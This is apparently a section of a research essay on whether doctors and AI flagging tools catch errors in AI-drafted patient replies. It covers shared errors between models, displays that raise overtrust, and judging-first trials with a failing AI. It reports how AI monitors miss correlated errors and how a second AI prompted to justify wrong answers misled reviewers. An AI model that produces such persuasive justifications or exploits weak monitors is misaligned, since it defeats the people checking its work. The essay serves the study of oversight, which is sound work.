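Asking doctors is unlikely to show whether they relax when an AI flags nothing, because people notice an interruption more easily than a slight drop in their own attention. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), only four of 65 radiologists agreed that they looked less thoroughly after the AI found no bleeding in the brain, while 20 said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions. But the British mammogram readers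 found far fewer cancers when the AI had missed them.

### Errors that the adviser and the tool share

So far, s has been a single number, but it can depend on the adviser. A tool that finds 70% of errors in a test may find a much smaller share of a particular adviser's errors if the two models tend to be wrong about the same things, because the adviser's mistakes are then the ones the tool is least likely to detect.

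Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the mathematics. Let p1 and p2 be the shares of false claims that each of two models wrongly accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. Suppose the adviser and the flagging tool each accept 30% of false claims, so the tool's sensitivity in a general test is 70%. If their errors are independent, both accept 9% of false claims, and the tool still catches 70% of the adviser's errors. If ρ is 0.25, both accept 14.25%, and the tool catches only 52.5% of the adviser's errors. In the worked example, the doctor would then catch 28.4 unsafe drafts instead of 34.5, and about two-thirds of the tool's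 benefit would disappear.

Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.25 between the written verdicts of 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on fixed claims. They note that errors may correlate more when one model judges text that another has written, as a flagging tool does.

Clinical tests show the same clustering. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven current AI systems on 32 real cases, most with X-rays or scans. Experts had chosen each case because it contained a trap. All seven systems failed 11 of the cases. If each system had failed just as often but independently of the others, all seven would have failed about six. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong answer. Routine cases would presumably produce fewer shared failures, but a doctor would most want a second opinion on cases like the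 ones tested.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 written radiology questions and combined some of them into groups of three that voted on each answer. Without reference material, the groups were wrong on about 17% of questions on average. On about a third of those (5.9% of all questions), all three models gave the same wrong answer, so a doctor would have seen no disagreement to warn of the error. The most dangerous errors were concentrated in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst, more than half of the 34 models chose an answer that could lead to serious harm.

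The pattern extends to law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Chance explains some of that agreement, because each question had only three wrong options, but not most of it. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The weaker models in the group may account for part of that gap.

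### Whether a different model solves the problem

Taking the flagging tool from a different developer can help, but the tool may still share the advising model's blind spots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do more accurate models, whoever makes them. The problem may therefore get worse as models improve. Manrique and colleagues likewise found that models grouped by ability more than by developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet, which comes from the same developer.

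Gorbett and colleagues measured the effect of pairing models from different developers, using detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its written verdict. With one type of detector, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A clinic would therefore learn much more by testing its own adviser and tool together than by checking that they come from different companies.

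Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, got a more encouraging result with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A weaker outside model did no better than the original.

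Some evidence suggests that blind spots overlap less than this. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three leading models checked whether AI agents had met a list of requirements, and the models' errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models tested failed together on about 5% of the questions in a mathematics benchmark, but on none of 130 graduate-level science questions. The science result is of limited use to a clinic because it shows only that at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly, whereas a clinic will run perhaps one to three models and cannot tell in advance which is right.

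Flaws in the tests can also make models look more alike than they are. If the official answer is wrong, every competent model appears to make the same mistake. Some of the hardest Colombian questions referred to a document the models never received, and one had a misprinted option. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two quite different kinds of automated judge made largely the same errors when scoring work against a list of criteria. Shared training could explain this, but so could disagreement among the human raters who set the standard.

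The studies make it a poor assumption that models err independently. How much their errors overlap varies with the task and the pair of models, so the studies do not yield a single figure. Averaging three models' ratings, as in the traffic-light trial, does little to catch a mistake that all three share with the adviser. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli's estimate that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much independent information as two.

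Giving the tool different information may help more than changing the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* argues that AI judges add most when they read evidence the first model did not use. A second model that reads only the patient's message and the draft cannot detect that the patient takes warfarin, even if it was trained very differently from the first. A weaker model with access to the medication list could find it there.

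Wind and colleagues' results give this limited support. When the models received a short explanation written by a clinician, the rate of high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinician knew the right answer, so that reduction is the most that good evidence could achieve. When software instead looked up the evidence in an online radiology reference, the rate fell only to 9.6%.

The extra information can be wrong, and a flagging tool may rely on it too much. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models notes from a program that analyses computer code. False notes that the code contained a safety check cut the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms did not significantly reduce their accuracy.

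## Verdicts, explanations and evidence: whether a look of thoroughness earns undue trust

A tool that finds warfarin on a patient's medication list can warn the doctor by showing a red light, a confidence level, an explanation, or the line of the record that names the drug. In several experiments, people who saw an AI's verdicts and explanations accepted more of its mistakes than people who saw only the evidence, so showing all four may not be safest, even though it gives the doctor the most information.

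### Ten ways to display the same check

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared such displays in an experiment at Google DeepMind with the same three roles as the clinic. Google's chatbot Gemini was the adviser, and the test material was sentences from its replies to real users. A second model, the flagging tool, searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. Members of the public then reviewed the sentences, and the researchers scored their judgments against the majority view of three trained fact-checkers.

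The checking model always split a sentence into separate claims, searched for evidence on each, copied out the most relevant quotations, explained what they implied and then gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority verdict as the model's confidence. They could show or hide each part of the output without changing the rest.

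Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, took part. One group had no AI help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two complete outputs that supported opposite verdicts. Everyone could search the web, and every group with AI help saw warnings that the output might be misleading.

The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident, because the researchers planned to leave those to people. The model's verdict was right for 60.5% of them.

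| What reviewers saw | Accuracy when the verdict was right | Accuracy when the verdict was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row and the model's 60.5% accuracy. Quotations helped reviewers when the model was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Reviewers who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the model was right, but they did much worse than unaided reviewers when it was wrong, which nearly cancelled the gains.

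A verdict alone did less harm. It improved accuracy when it was right, and the drop in accuracy when it was wrong could have been due to chance. When a confidence figure appeared beside the verdict, the drop was clear, even though the figure for these sentences was never much above 60%. The researchers had told participants to read the figure as roughly the chance that the model was right, but evidently such a low number did not make them cautious enough.

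Reviewers who saw only the search results, or two outputs with opposite verdicts, did about as well as reviewers with no help. They may have ignored what they were shown. The opposing outputs contained about twice as much text as any other display.

Based on the figures in the table, the full display would beat quotations alone only if the verdict were right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays worked better on sentences where the model was more confident. A clinic might still prefer quotations alone, because the extra mistakes with the full display are ones where the tool and the reviewer agree, so nobody is left to catch them.

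Offering some participants double pay for reaching 80% accuracy did not stop the reasoning and verdict from misleading them when the model was wrong. Practice made the AI's help less useful. In a later round, more experienced reviewers scored 74.1% on these sentences without help. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and the full display with a confidence figure lowered it to 70.0%. Professional reviewers may resemble this group more than they resemble the beginners.

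The advantage of quotations may be partly due to how the researchers defined a mistake. They classed the model as wrong if its final verdict was wrong, even if it had found good evidence and misread it. In such cases, reviewers who saw only the quotations could have reached the right answer. The result does not show that people would resist misleading quotations.

### Reasons from a second AI

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation from what the instructions called "a different AI".

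| Supporting material | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it and the 30% error rate. Irons and colleagues likewise report that people with explanations were much worse at detecting wrong answers. But these people also accepted almost every correct answer, so overall accuracy differed too little to rule out chance. A clinic that tracked only overall accuracy would have chosen the fastest display without noticing that it nearly halved the share of wrong answers people caught.

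The explanations also raised trust in the AI that had written the answers. Participants who saw them rated their trust in it at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups, although they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. A flagging tool's reasons may therefore increase a doctor's trust in the drafts even if she doesn't especially trust the tool.

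However, these explanations were unusually one-sided because the researchers had prompted the second model to justify every answer, even the wrong ones. Its output sometimes included objections anyway. The experiment was like using a flagging tool that passes many bad drafts and gives a plausible reason each time. It is good evidence that such reasons persuade people, but a tool designed to find faults would presumably endorse fewer errors.

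### Explanations and sources in the adviser's answer

Most AI drafts already contain some explanation, and many include links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to real web pages, both, or neither.

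| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

People who saw neither explanations nor sources agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what a clinic would want. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

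An explanation that contradicts itself can also expose a mistake. One answer from the chatbot Theta stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so differences between the questions could account for part of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions automatically, which a flagging tool could do.

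Sources may not always protect people from trusting wrong answers. Theta's sources were real and mostly accurate, so readers who opened them could often tell when an answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues warn that worthless sources or broken links could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from a study of 101 radiologists in the United States, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The radiologists were given 20 real cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4 as a short answer, as a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone, 7.2 points higher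 than the short-answer group and 9.7 points higher than the list group.

The formats also differed in how often wrong advice misled radiologists. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the short answer. With the list, they chose its wrong first diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. Length cannot explain this, because the lists and the step-by-step explanations both averaged around 200 words. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named possibilities create an "illusion of completeness", so doctors stop looking for a sixth. This is a hypothesis, because they did not measure whether the doctors had considered other diagnoses.

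GPT-4 also made different mistakes in each format. It was wrong in four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, but the first diagnosis on its list was wrong in seven. The radiologists may have followed the lists more often partly because those mistakes were harder to spot. When the researchers kept only cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in a separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness. The study is reasonable evidence that an explanation doesn't have to increase overtrust, but weaker evidence that step-by-step reasoning prevents it.

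### When an explanation makes checking easier

Blanchard and colleagues propose that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. One of Kim and colleagues' measures fits this account. People said they would ask a follow-up question 65% of the time after a bare wrong answer, but 28% of the time after a wrong answer with an explanation. This measure does not explain the drop.

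Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reply that the effect of an explanation depends on how much work it saves. In their view, people weigh effort against the benefit of being right when they choose whether to do a task themselves, check the AI's answer or simply accept it. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had no reason to use it for checking. For example, an explanation of the AI's answer to a reading comprehension question saves little work if the reader must still go through the whole passage to test it.

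Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. In harder mazes, where finding a route is much more work than checking one, explanations reduced overreliance. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. People also relied less on wrong answers when they were paid more for accuracy.

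This account can explain much of the conflict between the other experiments. A radiologist may be able to check each step of an explanation quickly against the scan in front of her. A reader who doubts Theta's explanation of an obscure fact has to open a source to check it. The account explains less well why the bonus in Jain and colleagues' experiment did not reduce overreliance. Perhaps checking facts on the web was still too much work for the money, but the researchers did not test that.

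In the clinic, a tool might explain a red light with "The medication list includes warfarin, which raises the risk of bleeding with ibuprofen." The doctor can confirm the first part by checking one line of the list. If the tool misses the problem, it might explain a green light with "The advice matches usual care for knee pain and sets a sensible time limit." Both claims about the advice could be true, and checking them would not reveal the drug interaction. An explanation can be easy to check and still direct the doctor's attention to the wrong question.

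The time each check takes also affects whether it is reasonable to skip checking unflagged drafts. With the 70% tool in the worked example, a doctor would find one error in every 58 careful checks of these drafts. If each check takes a minute and she considers a missed error as bad as losing 50 minutes, she should skip them. If a link to the record cuts each check to ten seconds, 58 checks take less than ten minutes and she should do them all. This assumes that the quick check finds errors as reliably as the slow one.

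### Whether reviewers open the sources

A link saves work only for someone who would otherwise have looked for the evidence. Kim and colleagues tracked clicks and found that 189 of their 308 participants never opened a source. Participants opened at least one source in about 26% of the cases where any were available. The figure was 64% in an earlier part of the study, when participants thought aloud as they worked, so being observed may make people check more.

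When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% of those who had sources but did not open them and 19.5% of those who had none. Even those who opened a source accepted most of the wrong answers. Careful people may both open more sources and answer better, so opening a source may not have caused the whole difference.

Sources can also make people more confident than they should be. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although about two-thirds of those answers were still wrong. In an earlier fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who saw retrieved passages were more confident in their wrong judgements than people who saw an AI's explanations.

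In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations reassure people regardless of their content. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate how much they trusted the answers. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. The citations were web pages relevant to the answer for some participants and random links from earlier participants' questions for others.

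Ding and colleagues found that citations increased people's trust in answers even when the citations were random, although relevant ones increased it more. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They could see a link's address by moving the mouse over it, but did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). When they looked at random citations, they trusted the answer no more than answers without citations. Sceptical people may have been more likely to look, so this does not prove that looking reduced their trust. The study measured only trust, not whether people acted on the answers.

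More detailed evidence may not change this behaviour. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits an AI's answer into claims and matches each with evidence from scientific papers. It marks unsupported claims and lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer leaves out. Twenty-six NASA researchers each edited two AI-written texts about Mars exploration, one with this interface and one with ordinary links to source passages.

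The researchers trusted the AI less when they used PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22), but they did not edit its text more. On a scale where 1 means no changes, their average score was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links. They clicked on evidence an average of 12.5 times with PaperTrail and 8.3 times without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They also found PaperTrail harder to use. One explanation Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest is that learning the interface took effort away from editing.

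Doctors in the MedStar simulation edited drafts but left the dangerous errors in, so the amount of editing is a poor measure of checking. PaperTrail's users may have made better changes without making more. The study also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, several for rushing or ignoring the interface, so busy professionals might use the evidence even less than these results suggest.

Clinicians like evidence they can open quickly. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026), 46 clinicians tried a summary in which every sentence was a link. Clicking a sentence opened the original note and highlighted the best match, much like the links NYU Langone added to its summaries. The clinicians gave the interface an average usability score of 86 out of 100. One said the interface made it "much easier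 to trust the summary."

The researchers did not measure how many errors the clinicians caught, so it is unknown whether that trust was deserved. Two of the three researchers also work at the company Abstractive Health. The software classed a sentence as "verified" if its similarity to a sentence in the note reached 0.70, a threshold the team chose by reviewing examples. But a sentence can be similar to one in the note without being supported by it. "The patient takes warfarin" and "The patient no longer takes warfarin" are very similar but have opposite implications for the doctor.

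Links from the draft to the record also can't reveal a missing warning, because they are attached only to statements the draft contains. In the warfarin reply, the doctor could check every link and still not learn what the draft left out. PaperTrail's list of omissions is closer to what she needs, provided that it includes the missing warning and she reads it.

### Length and badges as signs of quality

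*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) provides direct evidence that length can earn undue trust. People were more confident in an AI's answers when the explanations were long than when they were short, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Spitzer and colleagues' two longer formats were similar in length, which suggests that content can matter more than length.

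People may also overestimate how much an explanation has taught them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

People can be reassured just by having the option to check an answer. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), participants used an AI tool with functions for finding sources, double-checking answers and comparing them. One said that even without a double-check result, being able to use the comparison "increases my trust". Several felt more confident because the tool had more than one of these functions. These interview comments don't measure how often people checked or what they missed.

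A "verified" badge suggests that someone has already done the checking. *Verified, not generated* (2026) examines a university course whose AI-written study materials were labelled as verified by an expert. Students' accounts suggest that they relied on the label instead of checking the materials themselves. They had good reason to, since they knew the verifier from tutorials and the verifier had checked the materials. A badge from an automated tool has no such person behind it, so the students' trust may not extend to it.

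The same study warns that a label can stay in place after the checking behind it has become superficial, for example because the amount of AI material has grown faster than the time available to check it. It recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when. A flagging tool could likewise replace a bare green tick with "Compared with today's medication list; allergy record unavailable." The doctor would then know that she still had to check for allergies. But a long list of completed checks might look so thorough that she doesn't read the draft, and none of these experiments tested such a list.

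## What the reviewer adds, and whether judging first protects it

However well a tool displays its results, human review helps only if the reviewer's changes do more good than harm. That gets harder as the adviser improves. Let a be the share of drafts that the adviser gets right, c the reviewer's catch rate, and f the share of good drafts that she spoils. Review raises the number of right answers only if

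(1 − a) × c > a × f

Suppose a reviewer corrects half the bad drafts. If the adviser gets 80% of drafts right, she can spoil up to 12.5% of the good ones before her review lowers accuracy. If the adviser gets 95% right, the limit is 2.6%, and at 99% it is about 0.5%. A reviewer whose habits never change could therefore start to lower accuracy because the adviser got better.

### The case against routine review

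In the JAMA article *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that autonomous AI is close to providing better care than physicians who use AI. They claim that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at taking histories, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease.

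Their argument about review relies heavily on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Combining people and AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but gave worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. As a clinical example, epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, while physicians using it scored 76%.

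Emanuel and colleagues offer two explanations. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on the subject find it, and the tendency is strongest among experts. The other is deskilling. Doctors who rely on AI get less practice at the work they are supposed to check.

If they are right, a hospital that makes doctors approve all AI advice is paying for review that lowers its accuracy. It would do better to let AI act alone where it clearly outperforms doctors and use doctors where they still improve the results. Emanuel and colleagues would keep doctors involved in radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. Vinod Khosla, one of the four, later co-wrote Khosla Ventures' *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, which calls for experiments that "put AI in control".

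They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. In one comparison, the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Khosla also invests in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an AI clinic company that another co-author runs. But the studies mostly used models that have since been replaced, so AI alone would probably do better now. The advantage also depends on the task. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found that AI-led teams did worse than AI-assisted teams at checking whether social science findings can be reproduced.

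In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that a better diagnosis score may not mean healthier patients. He points to the randomised trial of AI Consult in Kenya, where documented decisions improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall. That trial tested clinicians using AI, so it is weak evidence about AI alone, but his warning applies to most of the studies that Emanuel and colleagues cite.

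The professional bodies reject the conclusion. The American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) accepts that medical practice must change with the technology but, Axios reports, insists that doctors' lasting responsibilities, including human connection and clinical judgement, stay much the same. This only partly answers Emanuel and colleagues, since a doctor could be indispensable to her patients and still introduce errors when approving drafts.

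The American College of Physicians disagrees more directly with Emanuel and colleagues. In its 2026 ethics paper, the College holds that autonomous AI should be rare and confined to simple, low-risk decisions, and that a clinician must always be available to step in, according to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026). It therefore wants doctors involved in the complex decisions where Emanuel and colleagues expect doctors to do harm.

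Keeping the doctor can be worthwhile even if she lowers accuracy. Suppose the adviser gets 990 of 1,000 drafts right, and she corrects five of the ten bad ones but needlessly changes ten good ones, leaving 15 faulty replies instead of ten. If each needless change only tells a patient to phone the pharmacist first, and each correction prevents a serious bleed, her review still does much more good than harm. With these numbers, it does more good than harm whenever a missed error is more than twice as bad as a needless change.

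### Sending only some cases to people

A clinic could also use people only for cases where they are likely to be right and the AI wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested how much this might help. GPT-5-mini and more than 420 members of the public answered questions on subjects ranging from general knowledge to deceptive AI behaviour, and the people did not see the AI's output. Simple rules then chose between the AI's answer and the people's majority answer, based on how confident each side was.

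On 952 test questions, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. The best rule scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions, over the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule could not have gained much more than that. The AI's confidence was also little help in identifying those items. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

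Sending uncertain cases to people also assumes that people do better on them. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, compared with 28.4% for unaided people. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that doctors judging medical advice might do much better than the public did here. But current AI advisers are also stronger than GPT-5-mini, so there are fewer errors for anyone to find.

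An October follow-up found more room for improvement. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so a rule that always picked the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%.

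Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination with hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. The follow-up therefore raises the possible gain but not the gain anyone has achieved. Part of the increase comes from the choice of tasks, because the researchers looked for ones on which models scored below 70%.

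The follow-up gives a better reason to keep people involved. People's errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini did with each other (0.60), so a person can catch some mistakes that a second model would share.

That advantage shrank when people saw the AI's suggestions. On items Sonnet got wrong, groups working unaided were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups shown three candidate answers with reasons. On items Sonnet got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the suggestions. For detailed unsafe plans, the share that people judged correctly fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. This was not designed as a causal comparison, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. However, the DeepMind experiment on displays found a similar pattern.

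Confident AI predictions can also make people try less hard. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found this in an online fact-checking experiment, although participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall. The paper's method uses such measurements to decide which cases to automate and which to give to a person with AI help. Breast screening suggests that sorting cases this way can work, but the scores there separated healthy women from women with cancer far better than the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

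### Judging first while the AI fails

If seeing the AI's answer weakens people's own judgement, an obvious remedy is to ask for their judgement first. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy with an AI that gradually broke down.

The study's 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors. All read beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Half saw its verdict before each recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, and then saw the verdict and could change their answer.

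The sounds came in four blocks of ten. The researchers set the AI's verdicts by hand so that it was right on nine sounds in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Participants' final answers were 81% correct in the first block and 58% correct in the last. Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the group that judged first scored 52% and the other group 65%.

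That gap is large but uncertain, because scores varied widely and each group had only 24 people. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The two groups also did about equally well over all 40 sounds, so the group that judged first was probably slightly ahead in the earlier blocks. The trial is better evidence that judging first failed to protect people than that it harmed them.

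Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when asked directly about changes in the system.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The first is that the human and the AI together must beat the AI alone, and the second is that they must not do worse than the unaided human. In the first block, participants failed the first standard, scoring 81% when the AI was 90% accurate. In the other three blocks, they met the first standard but failed the second, doing worse than people had done before seeing the AI's verdicts.

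The standards lead to different remedies. Where a team does worse than its AI, removing the reviewer would raise accuracy, as Emanuel and colleagues argue. Where a team does worse than an unaided doctor, the clinic should remove the AI. But a clinic rarely knows which situation it is in, and a reviewer can also protect against AI failures. In this trial, the reviewer lowered accuracy by about nine points when the AI worked well and raised it by 58 when the AI failed completely. If those were the only two possibilities, keeping the reviewer would be worthwhile only if the AI failed completely more than about 13% of the time, assuming every error is equally harmful.

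An AI that is wrong every time is an extreme test. The participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. They all went through the blocks in the same order, and the last block combined two kinds of malfunction, so the trial cannot show which one caused the drop.

### Why an independent opinion may not survive

In the last block there were two possible answers and the AI always gave the wrong one. It therefore disagreed with participants only when their first answer was right, so anyone who switched to the AI's answer replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

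People who judged first stayed about equally accurate in their initial answers across the blocks, but their confidence in those answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. They apparently took their disagreements with the AI as a sign that they were doing badly.

That conclusion was reasonable given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly and believes that the AI classifies 96% correctly. If their errors are independent, she should expect the AI to be right in 89% of the cases where they disagree. Judging first lets her form her own opinion, but it doesn't give her a reason to keep that opinion when the AI disagrees.

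The doctor could have noticed that the AI was failing from how often she disagreed with it. On the same assumptions, she should disagree with the AI on about 27% of sounds, but if it is always wrong, she will disagree on 75%. A busy doctor may not keep count, but software that stores her first answers can do it for her. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that recording a view first leaves an audit trail. A clinic could use that record to spot a failing AI even if its doctors gave in to it every time.

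Earlier results for judging first were more encouraging. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people a task with AI advice and tested three procedures meant to make them think before accepting it, including judging first. Taken together, the three procedures reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. People gave the worst ratings to the procedures that reduced overreliance most.

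Several differences may explain why the heart-sound trial found no benefit. Buçinca and colleagues' result is about how often people followed wrong advice, whereas Schlicker and colleagues' main measure was accuracy on all the sounds. The earlier participants also had explanations to think about, while the heart-sound AI gave only a one-word verdict, so someone who disagreed could replay the recording but had no reasoning to test. By the second block, the AI's stated accuracy of 96% was also no longer close to its actual accuracy. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so the explanation remains uncertain.

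Judging first might work better on AI drafts, because a doctor who disagrees with a draft usually has a reason she can check. Before opening the reply about the sore knee, she would look at the patient's record and write "no ibuprofen, takes warfarin". If the draft then recommended ibuprofen, she could resolve the disagreement by checking the medication list instead of wondering whether the AI was right. Judging first could also help her notice what a draft has left out.

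Judging first would take 20 minutes a day for 40 messages at 30 seconds each, which is more time than the drafts are likely to save. A clinic could require it only for messages about medicines or possibly urgent symptoms. A quicker version would let the doctor read the draft but hide the flag until she had recorded a decision. That might stop a clean result from making her less careful, but the heart-sound trial did not test this because it had no separate flagging tool.

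### When experts know that a machine gave the advice

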